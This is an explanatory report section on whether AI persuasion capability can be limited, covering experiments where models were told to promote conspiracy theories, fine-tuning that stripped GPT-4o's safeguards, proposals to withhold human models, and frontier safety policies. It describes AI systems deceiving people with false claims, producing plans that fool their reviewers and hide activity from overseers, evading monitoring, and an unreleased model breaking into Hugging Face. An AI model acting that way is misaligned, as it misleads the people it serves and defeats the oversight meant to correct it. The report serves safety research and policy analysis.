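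Some social knowledge is confined to documents that are easy to identify and filter out, such as scripts for telephone fraud, interrogation manuals and guides to high-pressure selling. A model trained without them might be worse at particular schemes but not much worse at persuasion in general. In the British trials, models that concentrated on facts persuaded people better than models told to use techniques from psychology. Filtering out every book on influence could therefore leave in place the facts that accounted for most of the persuasion. Removing those facts as well would make the model useless for the technical jobs that developers want it to do.

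Persuasion would probably fail the retraining part of the test too. An 8-billion-parameter model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o without any retraining when another model chose among its drafts. Since the filtered biology models could use a passage included in their prompt, a model trained on data filtered to limit persuasion could presumably use a search engine to look up the arguments it had never learned.

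All this is reasoning by analogy, but a well-funded laboratory could afford a direct experiment. Researchers could train two models on the same collection, removing all text about persuasion, manipulation or bargaining for one of them, and test how well each persuades people and does mathematics. About 7 billion parameters should be enough, since Qwen1.5-7B wrote single messages roughly as persuasive as those of the best commercial models of early 2024. If the filtered model was less persuasive but equally good at mathematics, the researchers could measure how much retraining it took to close the gap in persuasion. The result would also help to assess proposals for models that know little about people. If the shared-base hypothesis is right, a filter strong enough to reduce persuasion noticeably would also make the model worse at reading and following instructions.

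### Restraining a model without removing the skill

Developers can also leave the skill intact and limit its use. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory.

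Three of the experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version that the researchers had trained further to remove nearly all of its safeguards. The second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The figures show how much people's beliefs changed during the conversation. There was no control group, but earlier studies of this design found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

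| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

A short instruction cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed its ability to argue against them. The model's own safeguards made almost no difference.

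Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But where the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard version's effect. By that estimate, weaker arguments account for around four of the seven points lost and non-compliance for the other three. The split is approximate because the model may have complied mainly when some true facts supported the theory.

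An accuracy rule restrains persuasion mostly when the conclusion is false. About nine in ten of the participants' conspiracy theories were false, so there were few honest arguments for them. On a question such as the minimum wage, by contrast, both sides have plenty of true facts. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under the rule, belief in the conspiracy theories rose by about 5 points, because a model can mislead by selecting true facts and omitting the context that would explain them.

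The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it complied | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 4% |

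GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%. It still moved people's beliefs by 14 points, but away from the theory it was told to promote, so a test that scored only movement in the requested direction would rank it as by far the worst persuader of the four. It could still change minds, but the experiment can't show how well it would promote a conspiracy theory if it tried.

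Restraints like these reduce technical skill little because they leave the model's abilities intact, which also makes them easy to undo. Whoever writes the instructions can delete the line about accuracy. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, has made Llama 3.3 70B more honest, but anyone running the model can turn the steering off. Refusals learned in post-training are harder to get around, though further training can remove a commercial model's safeguards, as it did with GPT-4o in the first experiment. A company can forbid such training and watch for misuse while it keeps the model on its own servers, but not after it publishes the parameters.

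## Proposals and rules for limiting social capability

Anyone who controls a model can usually undo a restraint that leaves its social skill intact. Some researchers have therefore proposed advanced AI that would learn little about people, or that would have no goals to pursue by influencing them. Companies and lawmakers have so far chosen other methods, mainly testing models and policing how customers use them.

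### AI that does not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more work into AI without "human models", their term for anything in a system that represents what people want, what they will approve of or how they think.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system's work is harder to check when the system has learned what its reviewers like. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and engineers review the plan. If the AI knows about transport but not about reviewers, a plan that looks good probably is good, but an AI that also knows what reviewers like may produce a bad plan that looks good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

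In a hypothetical example, half of an AI's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, chance of being good. If the AI has learned what reviewers overlook and gets 60% of its bad plans approved, that chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The share of all plans approved rises from 50% to 75%, so an AI judged by its approval rate would seem to be a better designer when it is less trustworthy.

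Withholding human models would not remove the problem entirely. If engineers keep rejecting plans and adjusting the AI until they like the results, they are also selecting for plans that fool them, though more slowly.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the AI. If it ends up with the wrong goals, a good grasp of psychology would help it hide its activity and predict what its overseers will miss. They consider human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning a small error could turn one into the other.

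Some proposals would withhold knowledge of people from an AI from the start, for example by training it in a computer-generated world instead of on human text and video. Such an AI could still prove theorems or work out how to manufacture things atom by atom.

Under a 2020 proposal called STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a model could work on protein folding or nanotechnology. The profits, or the advantage over competitors, could then support research on making broader systems safe.

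The STEM AI plan has known weaknesses. A powerful model of this kind could still develop goals that conflict with people's, and a model limited to its assigned problems could create a second model that reasons about the outside world. STEM AI also could not help with research on aligning AI with human values, because that research requires reasoning about humans. It might therefore speed up the construction of dangerous systems without making them safer.

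The models that now lead in mathematics are not STEM AI, however specialised they seem, because they first learn from general human text.

### AI that understands people but has no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals or means to pursue them, but its knowledge of people would not be restricted. Bengio and colleagues expect it to predict the behaviour of deceptive agents without being an agent itself.

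They see three uses for it: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. To block manipulation, it would need knowledge of what manipulates people, which Kumar and Garrabrant would leave out.

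Even a system with no goals can influence people. For example, publishing its election forecast can change how they vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. It would then have no reason to choose a forecast for its effect on voters.

A Scientist AI would therefore keep its theory of mind but would not persuade, negotiate or deceive on its own initiative. A user might still ask it which argument is most likely to change a particular voter's mind. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. They would rely on technical guardrails, security and the law to prevent this.

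### Objections and replies

Kumar and Garrabrant list several difficulties with their own proposal. One is that an AI with no model of people may not do what they mean. An AI told to minimise average journey time, for example, might cut off a suburb with few passengers because nobody thought to forbid it. Ordinary requests also depend on understanding the speaker, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found signs that models' theory of mind is linked to this kind of understanding.

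The usual reply is to give such an AI only tasks with a complete definition of success. This suits technical skill, since a program can check a proof without information about what the author wanted. But people would still have to turn their problems into such tasks, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit it is unclear how a superb theorem prover would lead to a better future.

Withholding human models could also make an AI harder to supervise. If people inspect its reasoning and correct it during training, the AI will probably learn about those people from their corrections. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an algorithm with no human input could sometimes provide the feedback instead. That would work for mathematics, but much less well for judging whether the AI is trying to mislead someone.

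Another difficulty is that technical material contains social information. A transit problem describes how people live, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Code is full of comments and names written for other programmers. Developers could reduce this information by generating problems automatically. Some would remain, but a model that could infer that its puzzles had an author would still have learned far less about people than one trained on millions of arguments.

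It is less certain that a model would be unpersuasive if it knew little about people. In the British trials, models persuaded mainly with facts, and giving them information about the listener added less than half a point. A model that knew a lot about tax policy but little about people might therefore still win an argument about tax. STEM AI would avoid this problem by excluding tax policy too. A model's ability to fool its own overseers, which Kumar and Garrabrant fear most, probably depends more on what it knows about them.

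Another objection is that a model confined to technical problems would give up most of the market, since tutors, office assistants and customer service agents have to talk to people. Defenders of such a model answer that a few scientific problems, such as curing major diseases, are valuable enough to justify a separate system. A company could also sell a conversational model of moderate ability and keep its strongest technical model for specialists. However, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that modelling humans may be the best way to do well even at some tasks that do not obviously involve humans.

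Most of these objections apply to a model that knows almost nothing about people. They are much weaker against proposals that would only stop social skill from rising further. A model with today's social skill can already follow instructions and hold a conversation, and developers could keep training it in mathematics while leaving out any training that rewards persuasion. This would be enough only if better reasoning and knowledge don't make the model much more persuasive by themselves.

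If a developer limits a model's social skill, a customer with a copy of the parameters could add it back by training the model on conversations. Filtering the training data makes this more expensive, as the experiments on biology and medicine found, and keeping the parameters private prevents it. Neither measure stops a rival from building a model with both social and technical skill. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end such a race, and hope governments will agree to it more readily if safer systems can provide many of the benefits.

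Competition can weaken other safeguards too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its protections against a tracked danger if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. Before doing so, OpenAI must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk and must announce it. It must also keep its protections stricter than the rival's.

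### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The same document contradicts Kumar and Garrabrant on the central question, stating that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". It also removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks before releasing a model. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI had tracked four dangers: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

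Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a danger only if it meets five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, the ability involved must be measurable, and the result must be one that people could not have achieved with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion does not meet these criteria, and that many of the problems it causes need solutions from society as a whole. The company now relies on rules against political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

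OpenAI does not explain which criteria persuasion fails, but the trials on people give its decision some support. Participants' opinions largely returned to where they started within months, so at least some of the effect is reversible. Persuading a voter is estimated to cost less than with traditional methods, but not so little that it makes something entirely new possible. Money lost to fraud is harder to recover, though, and an attacker can use deception as a step towards a different kind of catastrophe.

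Under OpenAI's framework, some social skills remain under study as a means to other harms, but persuasion itself is not on the list of dangers for further research. That list includes long-range autonomy, which can involve tricking people into giving access to a system, and undermining safeguards, which can involve deception.

Commenting on the change, Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the document, rejects the company's reasoning and argues that the need for a response from society does not excuse the developer. It also includes output from OpenAI's o3 model recommending that persuasion be restored, at least as a research category.

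The removal also affects what the public can learn about persuasion. For tracked dangers, OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which measures ability separately from willingness. OpenAI has made no such commitment for persuasion, although refusals have distorted many persuasion results.

### OpenAI's later rules

OpenAI added manipulation back to its published policies on 28 May 2026, when it released a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and other campaigns to manipulate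 public opinion.

OpenAI has set no levels of ability for manipulation, though it has set three for each of the other risks. The levels for loss of control even include skill at deception, from deceiving in narrow tests when prompted to evading human monitoring. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

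Monitoring can detect an organised campaign on OpenAI's own service, but it cannot show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. It also cannot track how people use a model whose parameters are public, such as GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it has not defined that level for manipulation.

The original framework may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August. The two reasons it gave were that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking and that an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Neither reason concerns persuasion. In September, OpenAI was still assessing Astra against the existing hacking thresholds.

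### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the company's safety rules, which added harmful manipulation to the risks they cover. The rules set critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. For manipulation, the concern is that someone could misuse a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour.

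Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, retains the manipulation threshold. It is in the section on misuse, where the protections are security measures and limits on deployment. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory. The company's studies randomly assign people to a model instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or material that does not involve AI.

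These studies measure the ability under debate, but setting a threshold for it does not stop a model from reaching that threshold. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google, when asked how it was limiting the danger, said it tracks the ability and has developed evaluations for it.

This approach is common in the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, counted twelve companies with published policies of this type. According to the comparison, these policies combine evaluations with information security, deployment safeguards and ways to hold the company accountable.

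### European rules

The European Union has both a ban on some AI systems and a code for developers. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, either by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies to selling such a system, putting it into service or using it. It does not limit how persuasive a model may be, so a developer can legally build one that is extremely good at honest argument.

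The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that companies signing the code agree to assess and reduce. They can reduce it by making their models less capable of manipulation or by using safeguards that leave the capability unchanged. OpenAI published its governance framework partly to meet the code, and the framework addresses manipulation mainly through monitoring.

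None of these rules requires a developer to keep a model's social skill low. They govern what companies measure, how they protect and release their models, and what customers may do with them. The strictest consequence in these rules is OpenAI's promise to halt development at a critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. That promise covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion.

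### What a threshold on general capability would miss

Many rules apply only to models above a certain size or general capability, because those are easy to estimate. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although Kimi K2.5 is far more capable.

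A threshold on general capability would fix that error but could still miss a persuasive model. A rule requiring persuasion tests for every model scoring above 135 on Epoch AI's index would have covered GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 but exempted the original GPT-4o, which scored 128.8. If the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored about the same, the rule would have exempted it too, although it shifted British participants' views more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 did, probably because of its post-training.

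OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. If a model is below the high level for every tracked danger, fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no new safety measures unless there is reason to believe they are significantly more capable. This makes sense if small amounts of extra training seldom create new dangers. But the framework does not track persuasion, so a version fine-tuned to be much more persuasive would not cross any of the levels.

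Some methods of making a model more persuasive do not change the model itself. For example, the small Llama model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o when a second model chose among its drafts. A rule would therefore have to cover the whole service and apply to any company that builds one from other people's models.

A trigger based on expected capability also fails when the developer's expectations are wrong. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol line, which requires about 20% more computation. That rule would not cover a smaller model trained specifically to persuade.

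Regulators could instead require a new persuasion test after any substantial post-training. Testing for a large jump would not take much time. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point rise with 80% probability takes 2 × (2.8 × 25 / 5)², or 392, conversations with each version of the model. At nine minutes each, that is about 59 hours of participants' time per version. Gradual increases would be harder to catch, since detecting a 2-point rise takes more than six times as many conversations.

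A single such test would not cover fraud or other forms of manipulation, because results on different persuasion tests agree poorly. A rule could also depend on how developers train their models. A company that rewards a model for changing people's minds needs data on whose minds changed, so it would know from its training records that it should test the model, however small the model is.
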